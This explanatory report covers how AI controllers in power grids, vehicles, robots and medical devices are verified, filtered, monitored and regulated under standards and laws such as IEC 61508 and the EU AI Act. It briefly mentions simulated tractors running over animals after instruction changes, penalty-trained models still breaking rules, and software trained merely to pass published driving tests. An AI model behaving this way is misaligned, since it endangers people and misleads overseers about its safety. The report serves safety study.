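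The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Each proof covers one piece of advice at one moment, so it doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. That also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network advises next.

These networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These results don't show how safe networks are in general, because the people who proposed the cases often removed easy ones or included some where they knew the property was false.

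The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. The properties proved for large networks are also usually narrow. The 138-million-parameter network classifies photographs, and in some of its 18 cases only one pixel may change. Another set of cases tests whether an indoor robot's vision model still recognises an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The robots that failed when researchers moved the camera faced much larger changes.

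Proofs about images also start from particular pictures, because no formula defines a person in pixels and so no tool can prove that a network recognises every person. Engineers can use a tool to check whether the network's answer stays the same for every small change to one photograph of a person, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about a photograph of somebody else.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One set of competition cases uses image classifiers trained this way. One network classified 83.5 percent of unchanged images correctly, and for 66 percent of images a tool could prove that it would stay correct however the pixels changed, by up to 0.8 percent of the brightness range each. A similar network classified 57 percent of unchanged images correctly, and the proof held for 35 percent when each pixel could change by up to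 3.1 percent. Ordinary networks score well over 90 percent on the same unchanged images.

Verification tools can have bugs. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that finished fourth, one from the winner, and none from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that other software can check. Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, while the computer running the network rounds them, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the hardware and software.

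### Proofs for networks that predict power flows

Verification suits power grids better than images because engineers can write a grid's limits as equations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to replace the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within those limits. On a grid with 793 buses, their fastest neural network was about 60,000 times as fast as the conventional calculation.

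The researchers compared ordinary training with training that also penalises the worst violation the network might cause. They then used α,β-CROWN to look for an upper limit on each type of violation at any demand between 60 and 100 percent of normal. The tool only checks whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes until it was narrow enough or time ran out. The table shows results for the 793-bus grid in "per unit", where 1 is the normal voltage or a reference amount of power.

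| Violation of a limit | Ordinary training | Training with worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proved limit on voltage violations | 53 | 0.35 |
| Largest generator-power violation in 5,000 tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proved limit on generator-power violations | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The ordinary network did slightly better in tests, but the proof showed only that its voltage predictions would fall outside the permitted range by at most 53 times the normal voltage, which is useless as a guarantee. The new training reduced that limit to 0.35 times the normal voltage, which is still large on a grid that must stay within 5 or 10 percent of normal. The true worst case lies between the 0.05 found in tests, which may have missed it, and the 0.35 from the proof, which is conservative.

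On the smallest grid, with 57 buses, Giraud and colleagues proved that no predicted flow would exceed a line's rating at any demand in the range. This guarantee applies only to an intact grid. The N-1 rule would require a similar proof for the loss of each component.

They also tested a network that predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. Its predictions always balance supply and demand, but the tool could not trace limits through that calculation, so the proof did not cover line flows, which operators most need to check.

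### How fast may the cart approach an obstacle?

Unlike verification, which examines a model before use, a safety filter checks each action of a trained controller during use and replaces any that would break a stated limit. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so it can work with a network far too large to verify.

Instructions and penalties are weaker safeguards because a prompt cannot enforce a constraint, and a model trained with penalties for breaking a rule may still break it (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Assured Autonomy*). For example, simulated tractors ran over animals after a small change in their instructions.

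For the warehouse cart, the filter can use the physics of braking. A vehicle that slows at a constant rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* if its speed is no more than

*v* = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

If the cart brakes at 2 m/s² and its measured distance from an obstacle is one metre, it may travel at up to √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second. But if that measurement may be half a metre too long, the obstacle could be only half a metre away, and the limit falls to about 1.4 metres per second. A filter that did not account for this error would allow 2 metres per second, and the cart could hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

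| What the filter must allow for | Highest safe speed at a reading of 1 metre |
|---|---|
| Nothing: exact reading, immediate braking at 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s |
| A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking | 1.8 m/s |
| A reading up to 0.5 metres too long | 1.4 m/s |
| A slippery floor that halves the braking rate | 1.4 m/s |
| All three problems | 0.9 m/s |

The equation is correct in every row, but the guarantee depends on accurate figures for the sensor, the delay and the floor, which engineers can get only by measurement. If the sensor misses the obstacle completely, the filter gives no protection.

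A filter that intervened only at the last moment would brake violently. Designers can avoid this with a barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin. For the cart, it is the distance left over after full braking:

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2 × *a*)

The cart is safe as long as *h* is not negative. The filter also limits how quickly *h* may shrink, for example by at most 20 percent of its current value in each control step. At 2 metres per second, with 20 steps a second, the cart covers 0.1 metres per step. It can hold that speed until *h* is 0.5 metres, because 0.1 is 20 percent of 0.5. After that it has to slow down, because the permitted loss gets smaller with each step.

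Full braking keeps *h* constant, so a cart that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available. If no safe action is available, a filter can reject every command from the controller and still fail to prevent harm. A humanoid robot that has begun to fall, for example, may have no safe action left.

Many machines have no formula as simple as the one for braking. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, mention predictive safety filters, which use a model of the machine to plan ahead and allow an action only if the machine could still reach a safe state afterwards. A simpler method hands control to a conventional system whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. Ullrich and colleagues note that it works with more kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

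### A filter under a grid controller

Benchmarks for trained grid controllers usually measure performance without guaranteeing that every action is safe. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) added a safety filter to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The study used Grid2Op, the simulator used in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. The controllers could disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the filter simulated the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 percent of its rating, the filter blocked the action and the controller did nothing instead.

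Malik trained the controllers on a small grid with 14 buses, then tested them on that grid after a forced line outage and on a larger grid, with 59 lines, that was not used in training. In his two-level design, a learned upper level chooses from a short list of actions and a lower level carries them out. Runs lasted at most 200 steps. A line loading of 1 means the line is at its rating.

| Test and controller | Average steps completed | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
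|---|---|---|---|
| Outage: ordinary controller | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Outage: ordinary controller with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Outage: two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid: ordinary controller | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid: filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid: two-level controller, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid: two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

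With the filter, the ordinary controller kept the grid running three times as long after an outage. But peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the 0.98 limit the filter was supposed to enforce, probably because the outage itself overloaded lines. Neither blocking further disconnections nor doing nothing relieves an overload, whereas the cart's fallback of braking makes the cart safer.

The two-level controller did much better, but the filter overruled it only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller. An outage test of the two-level controller without the filter would have settled this, but Malik did not report one. On the larger grid, the ordinary controller did almost as well as the full system.

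The filter also doesn't enforce the N-1 rule, because it doesn't simulate how the grid would behave after losing another line. Checking every possible line loss on the larger grid would take about 59 more simulations for each proposed action. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later. The filter also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the test, an advantage it wouldn't have on a real grid, where the operator's model would differ from the physical network. The work is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, so other researchers need to repeat it before anyone relies on the figures.

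### Limits on error from past data

Conformal prediction can limit how often the AI is wrong even when a network is too large for a proof and no equation describes the danger. NNV, one of the competition tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses it for larger networks, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

Suppose a grid operator has a model that forecasts tomorrow's peak demand, and records of the model's errors on 99 past days that were not used in training. The operator ranks the errors by size, finds that the 90th smallest is 800 megawatts (MW), and publishes each forecast as a range of 800 MW either side of the model's figure. If tomorrow resembles the past days, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. The chance that it falls in the first 90 places, and so within the range, is therefore at least 90 percent. This holds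 for any model, though a bad model will have a wider range.

The method also works for categories. A vision system can output a set of possible labels, such as "person or mannequin", that includes the right one at least 99 percent of the time. The robot slows down whenever "person" is in the set.

The guarantee holds only on average over all days. If 5 percent of days are heatwaves, the range could be wrong on every one of them and the operator could still meet its 90 percent target. The operator could calculate a separate range for heatwaves, but it would need data from enough past heatwaves.

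If new days stop resembling the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds. After a few large data centres connect to the grid, for example, every forecast might be 1,000 MW too low, and the 90 percent range would never contain the true figure. One remedy is to widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. This brings the long-run share of misses back towards the target, but only after the misses have occurred. The random checks that Manoharan proposed for contingency screening avoid much of this problem because the software takes a new sample in every control period.

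Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to guarantee a very low error rate, much as testing does. To guarantee an error rate of at most α, it needs at least 1/α − 1 past cases, which is 99 for 1 percent and almost 10 million for one in 10 million.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines these different kinds of evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this cart is acceptably safe around staff in this warehouse", and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can support separately. For the cart, they might be:

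- The filter never allows a speed from which the cart cannot stop. A mathematical proof supports this.
- The distance reading is never more than half a metre too long. Sensor tests support this.
- The brakes always achieve 2 m/s². Brake tests and maintenance records support this.
- The cart stays in the warehouse. Its navigation limits support this.

The weakest claim determines most of the risk. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and someone steps into the cart's path once every 100 hours. To meet the limit, the cart can fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. If the brakes underperform once in a million encounters and the distance reading is off by too much once in 10,000, the cart fails about ten times as often as the limit allows, even if the proof about the filter is perfect. The engineers need a better sensor or a second independent one, because more work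 on the proof would not lower the failure rate.

Reviewers look for unsupported claims and hazards that nobody listed. The assessors who switched on a GPS jammer, for example, found a dependency that the developers had denied. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found worse flaws in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, after one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

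The same mistake is easy to make with a trained model that has a long record of good results. An AI safety case also goes out of date faster than most, because an update or a change in the surroundings can undermine its evidence. Dai and colleagues propose that an AI should gain more independence only when its operators can monitor whether it stays within its constraints, copes with changed conditions, reveals its failures, recovers from them and leaves usable records. For each, the operators would need a measurable warning sign, a planned response and a person responsible for acting.

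Developers have also begun to consider safety cases for general-purpose AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of such cases, cites a template for a "cyber inability argument", by which a model is judged safe because it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. That argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. Nobody can make this kind of argument for a cart or grid controller, since any machine that can do the job has enough power to cause harm.

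### Can engineers guarantee the safety of more capable AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to AI systems at least as safety-critical as today's infrastructure. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. For the cart, the world model is the braking equation and the specification is that the cart must not hit anything. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of harm is below one in a million.

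The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is developing the idea through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), by the programme's director, describes the plan for power grids. Experts, with help from AI, would first write a grid's safety requirements as equations. A powerful AI would then produce a narrow controller for that grid and a proof that the controller meets the requirements. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. Operators would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the mathematical model used in the proof.

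In June 2025, Dalrymple reported promising progress but said that significant work remained before anyone could use the approach in critical infrastructure. Research teams were still developing the mathematical languages for describing complex systems and training AI to write reliable proofs. The programme also planned to fund researchers that autumn to work out what form a secure production facility and the institute running it should take.

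The main objection is that no model of the world is accurate enough. A proof covers only what the model includes, and accidents often involve something the model's designers left out. Dalrymple gives "never let voltage drop below X level" as an example of a requirement, and cites the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as the kind of event that AI could help prevent. But in that blackout the voltage rose too high, so a controller could have met his example requirement while the grid collapsed. A full specification would also include an upper limit, but somebody has to think of every such limit in advance.

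One reply is that an inexact model can still be useful if it covers everything that might happen. The cart's filter can work with an inexact distance reading if engineers have established that the reading is at most half a metre too long, though the cart must then move more slowly. If the reading at one metre could be a full metre too long, the only safe speed would be zero. This reply therefore works for machines whose uncertainties engineers can measure and keep small. It is much weaker for an AI that deals with people, because a model broad enough to include everything people might do would rule out nearly every action.

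Dalrymple proposes monitoring for mismatches between the model and reality. If the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, operators can switch to a conventional controller. This works well for slow changes, such as an ageing transformer, but may be too slow for a failure like the Iberian one, where the grid collapsed within seconds. The backup controller also has to be safe in a situation the proof did not cover.

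Dalrymple also compares these proofs to the calculations engineers use to show that a bridge can carry a certain weight. Bridge designers use imperfect models with great success, but they know from long experience which simplifications are harmless, and they add generous margins for the rest. Engineers have similar experience with power line ratings and brakes, but very little with how an AI agent behaves in an office or a home.

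The dispute affects how much anyone should trust a very small probability. The true chance of harm is at most the proved chance plus the chance that the model is wrong in some important way:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm according to the model + chance that the model is wrong

If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its model leaves out something that matters, the overall limit is only about 1 percent. Making the proof's limit a thousand times stricter would hardly change that figure, while halving the chance of a modelling mistake would nearly halve it.

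## How do laws and standards limit the use of AI?

A safety case can keep an unsafe machine out of service only if someone has the power to demand one. Laws give regulators that power but often leave the technical details to standards written by committees of engineers. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a company that ignores one may have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

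### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, wrote that standards such as IEC 61508 "practically forbid" AI in many critical infrastructures. They cite two tables from the software part of the 2010 edition that rate design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). AI is "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above because it may make software harder to understand, predict, test and match to its specification, and more prone to design faults.

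The standard's wording does not ban AI. At SIL 1, the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry concerns AI for error correction, a much narrower use than, say, finding people in camera images. Engineers may also use a technique that is "not recommended" if they record their reasons and agree on them with the safety assessor. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a favorable passage from another part of the standard about AI supporting supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". The tables also don't apply to AI outside the safety function.

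IEC 61508 permits trained models in principle but offers almost no practical route to using them at SIL 2 or above. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) explains that the standard's techniques cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. A developer who persuaded an assessor to overlook the table would still lack an accepted way to meet many of the other requirements. The effect is visible in railways, which do not currently use AI where they need high integrity levels, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where speed control and the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes are SIL 4, and door management is SIL 3.

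### What the newer standards allow

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it using existing functional-safety standards.
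- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gaps.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small network that engineers can verify over its whole input range might be in Class I or II. A large language model that decides when a machine should stop would probably be in Class III.

TR 5469 is only guidance, so nobody has to follow it, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of good practice. He also argues that it defines AI too narrowly, as a trained model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin shows that this description doesn't fit controllers like the neural network NASA tested in an F-15, which helped control the aircraft and adapted to damage.

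A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, says that engineers should use the new specification alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

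A third edition of IEC 61508 is also close to publication. The IEC's draft scope for the general part requires Class I software to meet IEC 61508 alone and Class II software to meet TS 22440 as well. The general part provides no route for Class III software. The IEC's draft of the software part mentions Class III but doesn't make clear what rules would apply. According to IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development, voting closed on 13 November 2026.

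Cars have their own functional safety standard, ISO 26262, which doesn't mention AI. Sovrano and Masetti took this to mean that AI is allowed, while the engineer who wrote the Analog Devices article thought carmakers would in theory have to fall back on IEC 61508. ISO/PAS 8800 now addresses AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, ways to contain failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers assign specific safety requirements to the AI within the ISO 26262 process.

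*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, so that the car does not need a physical sensor. Engineers can state how large an error in the angle is tolerable and test the network against that limit, which is much harder to do for a pedestrian detector. ISO/PAS 8800 allows both systems, but it does not make the evidence for them equally easy to get. It is also an early form of standard, and ISO registered the first part of a full series as a new project only on 7 October 2026.

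### Power grids: results and cyber security

US power companies must meet NERC's reliability standards, which mostly specify results, but they do not need a regulator's approval for each program in their control rooms. For example, transmission operators must assess at least every 30 minutes how contingencies would affect their grid. They may use a trained model to help, as long as the assessment is adequate and the grid stays within its limits. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and investigate violations, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

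NERC's cyber-security standards apply more directly to the software. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026) lists three that apply to AI connected to grid equipment. CIP-005 controls access to protected networks, CIP-007 covers the security of the systems on them, and CIP-010 requires companies to track and control changes. Frequent updates make these duties hard to meet. A company that retrained a model every night would make 365 changes a year and might have to document each one.

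These standards protect equipment whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that reviews the next day's maintenance requests may therefore fall outside them, even though an error it makes overnight could weaken the grid the next afternoon.

### Medical devices: permission before sale

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before sale in the United States. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

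Repeating the FDA's review each time a maker improves the AI model in a cleared medical device would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. For example, a maker could retrain a tumour detector on scans from a new machine, as long as its sensitivity stayed above a stated level on a test set specified in the plan.

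The FDA's wider guidance on AI devices, dated January 2025, is still in draft. Taylor reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising it and drafting guidance on generative AI.

### Vehicles: self-certification and recalls

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and do not need approval from NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, before selling them. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests how well software drives. If a maker discovers a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. States can require their own permits, as California does for robotaxis.

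The US system lets makers of automated vehicles introduce improvements quickly, but federal regulators often learn of a driving fault only after it has appeared on public roads. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of automated vehicle before it can be sold.

### Aviation: certification before flight

An aircraft maker must convince a regulator that a design is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. For airliners, catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as fewer than one per billion flight hours. Testing cannot show that software meets this standard, so certifiers rely on written requirements, which a trained model lacks.

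EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Like EASA's earlier guidance, they leave more autonomous systems until later. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, extends the usual process to data and training. Applicants have to define the model's operating domain, show that the data represent it, measure performance on separate data, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one tested. The proposals clarify what evidence applicants should collect, but showing very low failure rates remains difficult.

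### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" AI. This includes safety components used to manage road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

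The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Sovrano and Masetti observed that the proposed Act treated risk qualitatively, while IEC 61508 treats it quantitatively. The final Act is also qualitative and doesn't specify how often a safety component may fail. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

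These duties do not yet apply. They were due to cover infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. AI already on the market by those dates is generally subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The Act is also unclear about which grid software it covers. Its definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property. However, its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI that sets the output of power stations might not count as a safety component, even if its mistakes could cause a blackout.

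The EU AI Act applies indirectly to cars, tractors, trains and aircraft. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries, so EASA's proposals are one way to bring those requirements into aviation.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter about who checks a safety function. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, before they are sold. A vision system that learned to recognise workers and stop a robot could therefore need outside assessment, while a conventional laser scanner could go through a simpler process.

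It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers only models that continue to learn in use or any model that acquired its behaviour through training. Most trained models stop learning before sale, and their parameters stay fixed until the maker issues an update, so under the narrower reading most current vision systems would escape this requirement. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because a fixed model can have the same blind spots as one that keeps learning.

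The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. Such software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Investigators of robot injuries often lack this information.

### What happens when a developer retrains a model?

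Suppose a developer retrains a detector on newer data, and its overall miss rate for dangerous cases falls from 2 to 1 percent. But the miss rate for one rare kind of case, such as a person lying on the ground or an unusual tumour, rises from 5 to 20 percent. Cases of this kind make up 1 percent of the total.

In a test with 10,000 dangerous cases, total misses would fall from about 200 to 100, so the new version would look twice as good. The test would include about 100 of the rare cases, and misses among them would rise from about 5 to 20. The developer would probably notice the increase if it reported those cases separately, but not if it looked only at the total.

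| Setting | What the developer or operator must do | When the new weakness might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| US grid control centre | Document the change and check its effect on cyber security | After poor results, unless the company tests the model further |
| US medical device | Follow the authorised change plan, or decide whether the change needs a new submission | Before use, if the plan requires results for the rare group |
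| US automated vehicle | Nothing that needs federal approval | Often after incidents on the road |
| Aircraft | Obtain approval for a change that could affect safety | Before use, if the tests cover the rare case |
| EU machine with a self-evolving safety function | Report changes that may affect compliance to the notified body | Before use, if the body asks for the right tests |
| EU infrastructure, from December 2027 | Repeat the self-assessment after a substantial modification | Before use, if the provider's own tests are good enough |

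The AI Act, like the FDA, lets developers plan changes in advance. If a high-risk model continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The benefit depends on how specific the plan is. The retrained detector would satisfy a plan that only promised to "improve performance", but not one that set a minimum sensitivity for each important group.

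The functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse a software change and repeat the affected parts of the safety work. Retraining may change the whole model, so nearly all of that work could need repeating. According to IEC (2026), the new edition of the standard's software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything. These tests would reveal a weakness in rare cases only if they included enough of those cases. Scholz and colleagues likewise write that model updates in cars must trigger a reassessment of safety assumptions.

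### Where rules are missing

State commissions regulate much of what US utilities do, including on local networks that NERC's standards mostly don't cover. As of August 2026, no commission had specifically addressed utilities' use of AI in operations, according to Mondaq, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. It asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Utilities' general duties to provide safe and reliable service still apply when they use AI, but no state commission has told them what tests a model must pass or which decisions people must make.

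After an accident, injured people or customers can sue, but the outcome is hard to predict. The same analysis suggests that a power company could face a negligence claim for inadequate testing or oversight, and its supplier could face a product-liability claim for a defective algorithm. Some insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI. Uncertain liability can encourage caution, but engineers can't use it to determine what level of risk is acceptable.

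US law leaves a gap in medical device regulation by exempting some software that advises doctors, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA authorisation, and the FDA first authorised an AI diagnostic tool for sepsis in April 2024.

The United States has no federal test of how automated vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants objective standards so that makers can know whether a vehicle complies. The agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping the requirements for braking performance.

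Published driving tests would be better than none, but developers could train their software to pass them. The software could then fail like the network that recognised a barrel-shaped test object and ignored people. NHTSA could reduce this risk by varying the scenes and keeping some secret, although makers would then have less of the certainty Morrison wants to give them.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require makers of automated vehicles to submit safety cases and would override conflicting state bans on manufacturing. Companies that comply could still be sued. The bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 but was still in committee when National Law Review described it, before July 2026. The Senate's Stay in Your Lane Act focuses more on limiting where and when automated vehicles may operate.

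Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. The state considers these notices when it decides on permits. The notices could reveal repeated violations before anyone gets hurt, but only violations that an officer observes. Companies must also provide an emergency hotline and be able to move their cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request.

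### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

Sovrano and Masetti argue that IEC 61508 blocks AI that could save energy and reduce pollution. Their examples include controlling the heaters that keep railway points free of ice and predicting which alarms in a chemical plant will repeatedly switch on and off. These benefits are plausible, but many such uses don't require AI inside a safety function. A model can decide when to heat the points while a conventional interlocking system checks that they have moved fully before letting a train through. A mistake by the model would then delay the train without endangering it. Their objection is stronger for tasks such as recognising a person, where conventional software offers no good alternative.

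They also expected EU standards bodies and the IEC to adapt or replace IEC 61508 by 2024 and probably open it to AI, but the third edition was still unpublished in November 2026. Delays in standards don't necessarily keep AI out of use. A robotaxi can carry passengers in the United States without meeting any federal standard for its driving, while a much simpler trained model in a factory emergency stop may have no accepted route to approval. This difference has more to do with how each industry's rules developed than with how dangerous the machines are.

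The rules leave much to the companies they regulate, which critics can cite as evidence that they are too weak. In the EU, providers of infrastructure AI will usually judge for themselves whether their systems meet the requirement for "appropriate" robustness, and different providers could set very different limits. An exact limit would be easier to enforce, but a single figure for every use would be too lenient for some and too strict for others. IEC 61508 avoids this problem by deriving the limit from a risk assessment of each hazard. The AI Act could rely on this approach more explicitly through its supporting standards.

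Britain's approach is more flexible. The IET, a professional body for engineers, explains in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that UK authorities may require a company to demonstrate that its system is safe. Companies normally do this by following recognised standards, but they can argue from first principles where none exist. The IET expects AI developers to need such arguments because AI methods differ so much from those that conventional standards recommend. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high. This approach can accommodate a well-tested model that no standard covers, but it depends heavily on assessors who understand machine learning well enough to reject a weak argument.

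## Must safety be shown before an AI is used?

A British company that argues from first principles that a novel system is safe still has to know how safe the system must be, and whether anyone may use it in the meantime. People who call safety a prerequisite for AI can mean three things. The strictest claim is that an AI must meet a fixed limit on risk before anyone uses it. A weaker claim is that developers must show that the AI is at least as safe as what it replaces, such as a human driver or an older program. The weakest is that people may use the AI while they gather evidence about its safety, as long as restrictions keep the possible harm small.

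Suppose a controller may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, and the older controller it would replace fails once in 1 million. If an AI has run for 6 million hours without a dangerous failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 2 million hours. This is enough to show that the AI is safer than the old controller, but not that it meets the limit. After only 300,000 hours, the evidence would show neither. A company could still use the AI while gathering more evidence if an independent interlock kept the combined system within the limit.

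The debate about automated cars has mostly concerned how they compare with human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace this comparison to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles cannot be justified unless they are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

### The case for proof first

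Some harm is permanent. Waymo can update its whole fleet soon after finding a fault, but that doesn't help anyone the fault has already killed. The people at risk often haven't agreed to it, either. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with test cars, whereas the Wright brothers risked mainly their own lives. Early use can put present road users at extra risk to make cars safer for future road users, as Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, point out, and that future benefit may never arrive.

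When many machines run the same software, one mistake can cause many accidents before anyone reacts. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a serious crash once in 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in March 2026, would have almost six such crashes a day. If the company needed two days to find the cause and reverse the update, about 11 crashes would happen in that time.

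Failures also spread from one service to another. Dalrymple recounts how a fire at an electrical substation in 2025 closed Heathrow airport for a day and led airlines to cancel more than 1,300 flights. The blackout in Spain and Portugal a few weeks later paralysed transport networks, and at least eight people died. A company that assessed only the damage to its own equipment would leave out most of the harm, although neither case is evidence against AI.

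*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for using AI agents on power grids, gives another reason to set the rules early. Power engineers approve equipment before it is used and work before it begins. If regulators wrote the rules for an AI that was already running a grid, they would be under pressure to accept whatever it was doing. For example, an operator that had cut its staff would find it hard to switch the AI off.

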